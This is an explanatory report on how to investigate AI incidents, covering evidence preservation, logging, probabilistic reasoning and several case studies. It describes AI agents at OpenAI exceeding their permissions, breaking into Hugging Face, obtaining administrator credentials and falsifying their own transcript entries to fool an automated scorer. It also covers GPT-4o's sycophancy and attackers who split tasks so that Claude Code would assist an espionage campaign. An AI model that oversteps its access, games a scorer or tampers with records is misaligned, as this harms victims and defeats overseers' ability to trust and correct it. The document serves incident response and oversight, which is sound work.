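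Government bodies can compare reports from several companies and may have intelligence that no company has, but they depend mostly on developers and their staff to learn what is happening inside a developer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government interview developers' employees regularly, staff a hotline with AI security experts and place auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors. In one of its scenarios, employees are worried about a dangerous system but don't know whom in government to contact. Interviews and a hotline would help with that, but only auditors would let the government see the records for itself. Legal reporting duties can also leave gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover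 the internal model that carried out most of the July breach.

Outside investigators see what the developer agrees to show them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's security, its own investigation and the later attack on its infrastructure were out of scope. The investigators could not access OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data.

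The investigators' requests greatly affected which evidence they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts. A sample chosen for signs of an attack is a poor basis for estimating what share of the board's users joined the attack, because it leaves out many of those who didn't. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, its published account would have been much weaker.

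They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was sensible containment, but it meant nobody could test how the model behaved under slightly different conditions. METR thinks investigators need to run such tests and, according to The Decoder, wants them to have access to every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and the training data, which they could search for similar behaviour. In this case the investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts. A developer could keep a locked copy of the model and let outsiders test it under supervision, without network access.

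Access by invitation may also affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions. To their credit, they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction. That influence is a good argument for giving some investigators a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

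### Why records are missing or closed

Many systems delete logs automatically after a fixed period, and the OpenAI incident shows that this period can easily be too short. The agents wrote their first file to the package service on 20 April, 91 days before OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A 90-day log would have lost that file the day before OpenAI made the connection. A 30-day log would have lost everything before 20 June, including the first message on the board and the first forbidden internet access. Retention periods can differ between a developer's products and contracts, and the developer can change them. A business therefore needs to note which period applies to it before an incident, and check whether it covers written reasoning and tool calls as well as ordinary text.

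Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, may want an agreement that the provider will keep none of their inputs or outputs after it has answered. This protects patients and clients if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it also leaves the developer with no conversation to examine after an incident. If the retailer had such an agreement, the only copies of its customers' messages would be its own. If it kept none, nobody could look for the odd sentence that tricked the agent.

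Privacy controls can delay or prevent access to data. A developer may require staff to get approval before they open a customer's conversations, and users may have deleted theirs. Privacy rules exist for good reasons, but a response team that first learns about them during an incident will lose time. Developers can decide in advance who may approve emergency access and how to record it.

Trade secrecy mainly limits what outsiders can see. In their private report to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers state that, apart from redactions they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check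 this, but the researchers' assurance is better than OpenAI's alone.

Legal privilege can also keep an analysis private. OpenAI reports that its response involved outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. In the United States, companies can often keep work done for their lawyers out of later lawsuits. The protection generally covers advice and analysis rather than the logs themselves, but a company that expects to be sued has reason to be careful about sharing either. OpenAI still published a detailed log of events, even though lawyers were involved.

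The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of its use, because it receives no telemetry from the machines where others run it. Investigators then have to work from the victim's logs, the cloud host's records and whatever they can recover from the attacker's machines. According to Tech Policy Press, developers also have few or no tools for restricting such a model once it is public.

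Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. According to the account Schneier quotes, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a code sandbox that the agents had used and matched them with its own platform logs. GLM-5.2 helped it decipher most of the commands and data that the agents had encrypted.

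The METR and Redwood researchers also ran into safety filters, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber classifiers. The Record reports that OpenAI has since let Hugging Face use its models without the restrictive filters. Other victims may not get such an exception in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready on one's own servers, which seems right for organisations that can afford it.

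### What to preserve in the first hour

Forensic investigators generally copy the evidence that will disappear soonest first. The difficulty is that many of the actions that stop an incident also destroy evidence. Responders should therefore start with a stop they can reverse. The retailer can remove the agent's permission to make payments and leave its machine and logs alone. Revoking stolen credentials also destroys little and should not wait. After that, a sensible order would be:

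1. Start a log of the responders' own actions, with times. Without one, later investigators may mistake a responder's change for something the agent did.
2. Suspend automatic deletion, and ask the developer, the cloud host and other vendors to do the same. This takes minutes and may save more evidence than an hour of copying.
3. Copy the memory, running programs and open connections of the machines the agent is using, because a restart erases them. Hugging Face's attackers worked from many short-lived sandboxes, which might all be gone by the afternoon.
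4. Export transcripts, messages between agents and access logs to storage that none of the affected credentials can open.
5. Save the model version, instructions, permissions and safeguard settings before anyone reverses an update. If the retailer's developer discards last night's update, nobody can test whether it caused the refunds.
6. Copy whatever the agent left on outside services before asking anyone to take it down.
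7. Delete the agent's accounts and rebuild the servers.

This list is a proposal, but OpenAI's response on 20 July shows why some of the steps matter. Its responders preserved the agents' files in the Organization 1 account while removing them from public view, and those files held the credentials that led OpenAI to write to Hugging Face. If staff had deleted the files instead, the two companies might have taken longer to find the connection. That same day, OpenAI also copied the main message board and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The copy became one of the two main sources for the outside investigation.

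The rebuild of the package service two weeks earlier left outsiders with less to study. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and no messages from the ten days leading up to it. OpenAI later published the wording of a message from May, so the company still had some record of the earlier period.

Protecting people should come before preserving evidence. If the medical assistant is still recommending wrong doses and a full shutdown is the only quick way to stop it, responders should shut it down and accept the loss of whatever was in memory. They should also record the shutdown so that nobody later mistakes the missing data for tampering.

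### How much to log

The July incident is a strong argument for keeping more records of what AI agents do. OpenAI had focused its reasoning monitor on internal coding tools, but its research workloads turned out to need it badly. It now plans to extend the monitor to every workload that connects a model to tools. It is also setting a minimum standard for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative changes across its research systems. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked sharing incident information as the second-highest priority in AI security, and companies can share only what they have recorded. Some of the study's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations.

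The case against wider logging is also strong. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and a thief, a court or a curious employee might read any conversation that is stored. Logs can also help attackers. The logs Hugging Face analysed referred to stolen credentials, which an intruder could try to use. The Mixpanel breach involved names, email addresses, rough locations and similar details but no conversations, yet OpenAI still had to investigate because a vendor held data about its customers. Extra records also help little if nobody acts on them. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June but let the test continue.

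Much of this conflict goes away if developers treat their own agents differently from their customers' conversations. A test run like ExploitGym contains little or no private information about the public, and its agents may be far more dangerous than a customer's chatbot. Developers have little excuse for not keeping complete records of such runs for many months, in storage that the agents cannot reach. For customers' conversations, a better compromise is to delete the text fairly soon but keep version histories and alerts for longer, and to stop deleting an account's conversations as soon as there is an alert about it. But if a careful fraudster works for three months before setting off an alert, most of the conversations that would explain the fraud will already be gone.

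## Forming a first account and testing rival explanations

The responders' first account of an incident is hard to change later because other people start planning around it. The short procedure proposed below can help. The example is an invented developer that releases a new version of its chat model on a Tuesday morning. Some customers switch to the new version, while others stay on the old one. The number of users complaining about wrong or garbled answers rises from 40 on Monday to 130 on Wednesday.

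### From an anomaly to a set of predictions

Responders should first describe the anomaly without naming a cause, for example "complaints about wrong answers rose from 40 a day to 130." If they write "the new version gives wrong answers" instead, they will probably examine the model and neglect the servers. They might also overlook the possibility that the answers are no worse than last week and users are complaining more.

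Next they build a timeline. Each entry should record both when something happened and when the responders learned of it. It should include every change staff made in the days before the incident, however routine. Here, engineers updated the server software on Monday night, and a popular post mocking the new version appeared on Tuesday evening. If complaints began to climb before the release, something other than the new version must have caused at least the early ones.

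To work out what may be affected, responders then sort products, regions and customers into those with a confirmed problem, those checked and cleared, and those nobody has checked. Tired responders can easily mistake unchecked systems for cleared ones.

After that, the team lists rival explanations. The new version may be worse, there may be a serving fault (a fault in the machines and software that deliver the model's answers), or there may be coordinated misuse, in which a group of people work together to provoke bad answers. The list also needs a line for "none of these", because people tend to underestimate the chance of causes that a list leaves out. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978), people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the experimenters removed whole branches, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" far less than they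 should have. Hugging Face's first guesses about the model behind the July attack had a similar gap, since both assumed an outsider.

Before looking any further, the team writes down what it would expect to find under each explanation:

| Explanation | Do users on the old version complain? | What happens if staff rerun the reported prompts on a separate test machine? | Who complains? |
|---|---|---|---|
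| New version | Rarely | Errors appear with the new version only | All kinds of users of the new version |
| Serving fault | Often, if both versions share servers | Few errors with either version | Users whose requests went through the same servers |
| Coordinated misuse | Perhaps, if the group targets both versions | The group's prompts cause errors and ordinary ones don't | Mostly new accounts with similar wording |
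| None of these | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The more an observation's likelihood varies between the explanations in the table, the more it helps the team choose between them. The rise in complaints after the release fits every explanation, so it doesn't help. Rerunning the prompts would separate the explanations best, but it may take a day. Checking which version the complaining users had takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that while someone sets up the test machine. If a result is unlikely under all three named explanations, the team should consider "none of these" more likely.

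Responders also label every statement in the account as observed, inferred or assumed. "Thirty of the 130 complaints came from accounts on the old version" is observed if someone has looked up the accounts. "Old-version users are getting worse answers" is inferred from those complaints. "Both versions run on the same servers" is assumed until an engineer checks. Responders should list the observations behind each inference and, for each assumption, a person who can test it.

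Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, makes a similar proposal for AI developers. In the first six hours, the response team would preserve records and keep observed behaviour separate from interpretation. By the end of the first day, it would write a preliminary report that ranks the competing explanations, states its confidence in each conclusion, lists missing evidence and preserves investigators' disagreements. Xiyue presents this as an early-stage idea for others to criticise. Its best point is that the developer gets the technical evidence fastest but is also under commercial and political pressure to produce a coherent story quickly. Xiyue therefore wants an independent evaluator to examine the evidence before anyone treats the developer's account as final.

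### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose the check on accounts confirms that users still on the old version are complaining too. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this should change the team's mind. The team starts with a prior probability for each explanation. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of making this observation if that explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one:

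P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)]

Here Hᵢ is one of the explanations and E is the observation.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Serving fault | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Coordinated misuse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The new version has gone from the most likely explanation to the least likely. The observation is almost equally likely under the other two, a serving fault and coordinated misuse, so the team's next check should be one where they would be expected to produce different results.

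The arithmetic is correct, but the likelihoods are guesses. Suppose many old-version users had read the mocking post on Tuesday and started looking for mistakes. They would then be fairly likely to complain even if only the new version were faulty, and 0.4 might be a better likelihood than 0.1. With that one change, the posteriors become 0.42 for the new version, 0.38 for a serving fault and 0.21 for misuse, so the new version leads again. It leads whenever that likelihood is above 0.36. A team that reports "55 per cent serving fault" without mentioning this makes a guess look like a precise estimate.

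Counting the same evidence twice does even more damage. If the support desk and the social media team both report the same old-version complaints, and someone updates once for each report, the probability assigned to the new version falls to 3 per cent, even though the second report adds no evidence.

The table also has no row for "none of these". If the team had reserved a tenth of its prior for that row and scaled down the rest, it would still have needed a likelihood for an explanation nobody had described. With a placeholder likelihood of 0.5, "none of these" has a posterior probability of 0.14, and the serving fault falls to 0.47.

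Responders can partly remedy this. They can look up how often old-version users complained after past releases, which replaces an invented number with a measured one. They can write down their likelihoods before seeing the result, so that it doesn't influence their estimates. They can also try a low and a high value for each likelihood. If the same explanation remains the most probable each time, the exact values matter little.

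### GPT-4o: when good metrics fit both explanations

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI at first believed the update was a modest improvement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company trusted the metrics and finished the rollout on 25 April.

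By Sunday, staff had changed their minds because of user feedback and internal signals. That night they edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The favourable A/B result was weak evidence from the start that the update was an improvement. Users would probably prefer a better model, but they would probably also prefer a more flattering one, so the result was about as likely under either explanation. The testers' unease was vague, but it was more likely if something was wrong. OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong call and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers, though some of that is hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong, so it's hard to know how much their unease should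 have counted. It was at least worth asking them to spend another day working out what felt off.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed too. In its first post, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called that post relatively thin. On 2 May, OpenAI gave a more detailed but tentative explanation. It said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

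Fortune (2025) reported a different explanation from an outsider, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompt from the faulty version. He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and identified changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap, so the two prompts would probably have differed whatever the cause. A better test would run both versions of the model with both prompts to see whether the flattery depended on the model or the prompt. OpenAI's account of 2 May includes no such test. The company still carried out a full rollback after editing the prompt, which suggests that the prompt was not the whole problem.

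### Claude's lost quality: three causes at once

Users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that staff could not easily tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and that they opened an investigation only in late August. It was reasonable to think at first that a real fault was unlikely. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

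Anthropic's first public explanation, which Willison quotes, named a single cause. An update to the software that serves the model had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and engineers had reversed it. On 9 September, in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, the company described two separate bugs that affected other models and declared both resolved. Three days later it added another affected model. The postmortem of 17 September described three overlapping bugs:

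- From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16 per cent.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
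- From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), new code exposed a compiler bug that could make the software discard the most likely next word.

The complaints would have seemed contradictory to anyone looking for a single cause, because the symptoms differed between models and platforms and most users saw nothing wrong. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. The method in the worked example above would have failed here because it assumes exactly one explanation is true. Responders who suspect several causes can sort complaints by model, platform and symptom, then investigate each group separately.

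Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. But Anthropic also admits that when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. A timeline that included routine changes would have put the two next to each other.

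The compiler bug's history went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had been hiding a second, deeper bug. The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

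The postmortem is a good example of making clear how certain each finding is. Anthropic had confirmed that the compiler bug affected one model, Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were compatible with the bug. For Sonnet 4, it could not reproduce the bug but reversed the change as a precaution. In its notice of 9 September, Anthropic had stated without qualification that a bug, apparently the same one, affected Sonnet 4, so further investigation made it less certain. It also said in that notice that it had rolled out a fix for the routing error, but according to the postmortem, the rollout to Anthropic's own platform was complete only by 16 September.

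### GTG-1002: an account that outsiders could not check

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and that a handful of the attacks had succeeded. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002.

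The attackers had split their activity into small tasks across many accounts and told the model that it was helping with defensive security tests. Each conversation seemed innocent on its own, but putting the tasks together revealed the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such risks, described the detection to Congress in December, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). An automated system triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, staff mapped the campaign and banned accounts as they found them.

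Anthropic could observe what the accounts asked Claude to do, but it inferred its most quoted claim, that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It is also unclear what work the figure covers, because Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical operations" and a shorter web post applies it to "the campaign". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so it could not count human work done elsewhere. The figure is best read as a rough share of the steps visible in Anthropic's records.

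Anthropic also corrected its claim about the model's speed. The web post originally claimed thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The mistake mattered because Anthropic treats the pace as proof that the model was working autonomously.

Anthropic's attribution to China, made with high confidence, is also an inference. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide itself, targets that matched China's known interests, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and public holidays. Office hours fit anyone working in that time zone, and an impostor could copy them. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure of known Chinese groups, which would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them.

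Outside experts objected mainly to the lack of evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained no actionable intelligence and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often humans had intervened and where the model had failed. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

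Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint that defenders received nothing useful, but it doesn't help the public check the account. Published indicators would not settle the 80 to 90 per cent claim either, since they could confirm an intrusion without showing who chose each step. The details Easterly asked for would be more useful for checking that claim. There was little disagreement about the techniques, because Anthropic itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

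Some sceptics doubted that attackers could get so much out of the models. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could make models do what nobody else could. Later events undercut that doubt and make Anthropic's 2025 account more plausible, though they can't confirm its 90% figure. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described several attackers, including a hacktivist with stolen access keys, who had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims.

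### Anchoring, premature closure and structured methods

People who form an early account tend to adjust it too little. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it happens even when the starting point is obviously irrelevant. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. In an incident, the first victim count or the first named cause might have the same effect.

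Premature closure is stopping the search once an explanation seems to fit. Graber, Franklin and Gordon studied 100 cases of diagnostic error for *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) and found it was the most common reasoning fault. They knew the right diagnosis when they reviewed each case, so Dekker's worry about hindsight applies to their study too. Still, the term fits both the removal of the December workaround at Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to resume its tests after rebuilding the package service in July 2026 well.

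The best-known structured remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws a grid with explanations along the top and evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst tries to disprove explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. The procedure at the start of this section borrows heavily from this method. Unlike Bayes' rule, the basic grid leaves out prior probabilities, and an analyst who only counts inconsistencies will give a trivial one as much weight as a decisive one.

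Experiments give the method only weak support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an existing view, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that working intelligence analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of untrained colleagues. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps, and the researchers concluded that it may increase inconsistency and error. The last two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence against the method.

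These results are a good reason not to treat a completed grid as proof of a sound conclusion. They are weaker evidence against seeking a decisive observation, because the participants judged evidence that the experimenters gave them, while responders can rerun a prompt or ask another company for a log. Nobody seems to have tested whether the full procedure helps during a live AI incident.

Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to one, then averaging them across analysts. A response team can do a simple version of this in ten minutes. Each person privately writes a probability for every explanation, then divides each probability by their total. For example, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 1.4, so they become 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The team averages everyone's adjusted figures before discussing them, so that the most senior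 person's opinion doesn't become the anchor. Averaging won't help if the true cause is missing from everyone's list.

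## Checking that the evidence is complete, authentic and correctly read

Averaging a team's probabilities won't help if everyone worked from the same faulty records. The records may have gaps, someone may have altered them, or people or software may have misread them. Each fault needs its own test, because a record can pass one test and fail another.

If the log of the retailer's refund agent lists 340 refunds but the payment firm's statement lists 361, the log is incomplete. If the agent changed an entry to make its payment limit look unchanged, the log isn't authentic, even if it contains every refund. If an analyst counts a failed payment and its retry as two refunds, the total will be wrong even though the log is complete and authentic.

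### Tracing known events to the records

Responders can estimate how many records are missing by taking events they know about from another source and checking how many appear in the records they are testing. For example, the retailer could pick 60 refunds at random from the payment firm's statement and check whether its saved transcripts include the conversation behind each one.

Even if all 60 turn up, some of the other conversations could be missing. When a share *p* of events is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses in 60, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the transcripts lack at most 5 per cent of the conversations, or about 18 of the 361. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300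 traces with no misses, which is only practical with a longer list of events. A single miss in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Wijk and colleagues ran this kind of test on the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board, leaving out shared files, and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Their appendix lists these results:

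| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| A likely author whose transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| The author, but a restart had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| A likely author, with the action missing for no known reason | 1 |
| An agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| No author | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. It has seven messages with a known author but no known action, while the accompanying text gives six. One message has probably been counted twice, which hardly affects the conclusions.

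The researchers concluded that agents in their dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90 per cent of it. The figures differ because an agent in the dataset can have an incomplete transcript. The higher figure matters more for estimating how many agents took part, and the lower one for deciding whether any agent did a particular thing.

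Both are reasonable central estimates, but a sample of 100 can't rule out somewhat lower figures. With one untraced author in the sample, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the share of activity by known agents is just over 95 per cent. With 93 of the sampled actions found in the transcripts, the transcripts could hold as little as 87 per cent of the activity, at the same confidence level. The researchers separately estimated that restarts had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5 per cent, which they considered too high. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

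An earlier round of the same test had a much worse result. The researchers then had only the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for some failed searches, the 285 or so transcripts probably held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

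This test was very valuable. The researchers had already written an expanded report from those transcripts, with a warning that they might be missing important events. After OpenAI confirmed how much was missing, it invited them back to study a far more complete set, and they learned only then that agents had falsified some of their records. The difference between three authors and six is also a warning that a trace may fail because the record is missing or because somebody searched badly.

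The test depends on the list of known events. Wijk and colleagues drew their sample from the main message board, but agents also communicated elsewhere in OpenAI's package service, on an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that went through the package service, and the researchers found this plausible but did not investigate it closely. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from the sample, and probably from the larger set of transcripts too, because OpenAI chose those by searching for the board's name. For a stronger test, investigators could start with hostile actions in Hugging Face's own logs and ask OpenAI to find the agent behind each one.

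OpenAI's transcripts could in turn be used to test whether Hugging Face's log is complete. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, from the link-sharing site skybrian, quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover", grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had reported "tens of thousands" of automated actions and a full log of more than 17,000 events. "Tens of thousands" may be loose wording, but if it isn't, the log covers only part of what the agents did. Checking whether a random sample of actions from OpenAI's transcripts appears in Hugging Face's log would help to settle this.

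Even a very good result only limits how many records could be missing, and those records could still be important. If one per cent of the board's 70,000 messages and files were missing, that would be 700 records, and one of them could contain the password that responders need to replace. A random sample of messages will also come mostly from agents that posted often, so responders who care about quiet agents should sample agents first, then take a message or two from each.

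### Estimating what every detector missed

Sometimes there is no independent list to sample from. A developer looking for accounts in a fraud ring, for example, has only the accounts its own detectors have flagged. With two detectors, it can use their overlap to estimate how many accounts both have missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the next catch are marked.

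In an invented case, a classifier that reads conversations flags 120 accounts. A separate check of payment cards flags 50, of which the classifier had already flagged 30. The classifier therefore caught 30 of the 50 accounts that the card check found, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of the whole ring, the 120 accounts are 60 per cent of the total, and the total is 200:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 120 × 50 ÷ 30 = 200

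Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of accounts each detector found, and m is the number both found. The detectors found 120 + 50 − 30 = 140 different accounts, so about 60 remain unseen. Allowing only for chance, a rough 95 per cent range for the total is 160 to 235.

The calculation assumes that being caught by one detector doesn't make an account any more or less likely to be caught by the other. This is often false. Suppose the ring has 300 accounts. Two independent detectors that find 120 and 50 of them should overlap on about 20. But careless fraudsters may be easier to catch by both their words and their cards, which could raise the overlap to 30. The estimate would then be 200 accounts, which is 100 too low.

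Detectors that tend to catch different accounts cause the opposite error. Suppose the ring has 200 accounts. If the classifier works best in English and most of the cards the other check recognises belong to Spanish speakers, the overlap might fall to 15, which would double the estimate to 400.

False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two detectors are unlikely to flag the same innocent customer by chance. If ten of the 50 accounts from the card check are innocent, and the classifier flagged none of those ten, the correct estimate is 120 × 40 ÷ 30 = 160.

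The method would be easy to misuse on OpenAI's two searches for transcripts, which returned about 285 and 1,196 transcripts, with roughly 180 in both. The formula would suggest a total of nearly 1,900, but that number means very little because the searches had different targets. They were also dependent, because OpenAI included the message board's name among the search terms for the intrusion.

Responders should therefore choose detectors that rely on different evidence, such as conversation text and bank records. They should never build one detector from the accounts another has caught, because this almost guarantees a large overlap. If they suspect that the same accounts are easy for both detectors to catch, they can report the estimate as a likely minimum. Knowing that there are probably at least 60 more accounts is still much more useful for planning containment than knowing only that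 140 have been found.

### Finding out whether anyone altered the records

The agents in the OpenAI incident had a reason to falsify their records, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Agents that explained why said they wanted to fool the scorer, and none mentioned fooling people.

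All the falsified entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They found no transcript in which an agent had faked many entries to achieve something. But the 7 per cent is a minimum, since the search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the main board. A sufficiently skilful forgery might also leave no trace in the transcript. The researchers argue that crude tests are so far from perfect forgery that they would have expected to see some attempts in between. This argument is persuasive for agents who shared most of their discoveries with one another, but less so for a single agent that kept a method to itself.

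Investigators can reduce their dependence on such arguments in three ways.

**Independent copies.** A copy is independent if the suspect could not write to it. Some agents edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts that the researchers read, because a different system recorded those. Developers can extend this protection by immediately sending each record to storage that no agent's credentials can open. They can also give an outside organisation a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not that it was accurate then. The falsified entries would have passed every later hash check, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

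**Access history.** Investigators should list everyone and everything that could have changed a record between the event and the time it was copied. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for the service that hosted the board by 13 July, and OpenAI said they also had administrator access to the servers running it by 19 July. The agents may therefore have been able to change old messages for up to a week before the copy was made. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but every attempt they saw failed. They had no transcripts from the final days before the copy, so they could not check that period. They think significant changes are unlikely, given those failures and the agents' lack of much reason to make them, but can't rule them out. An earlier backup would have allowed a direct comparison.

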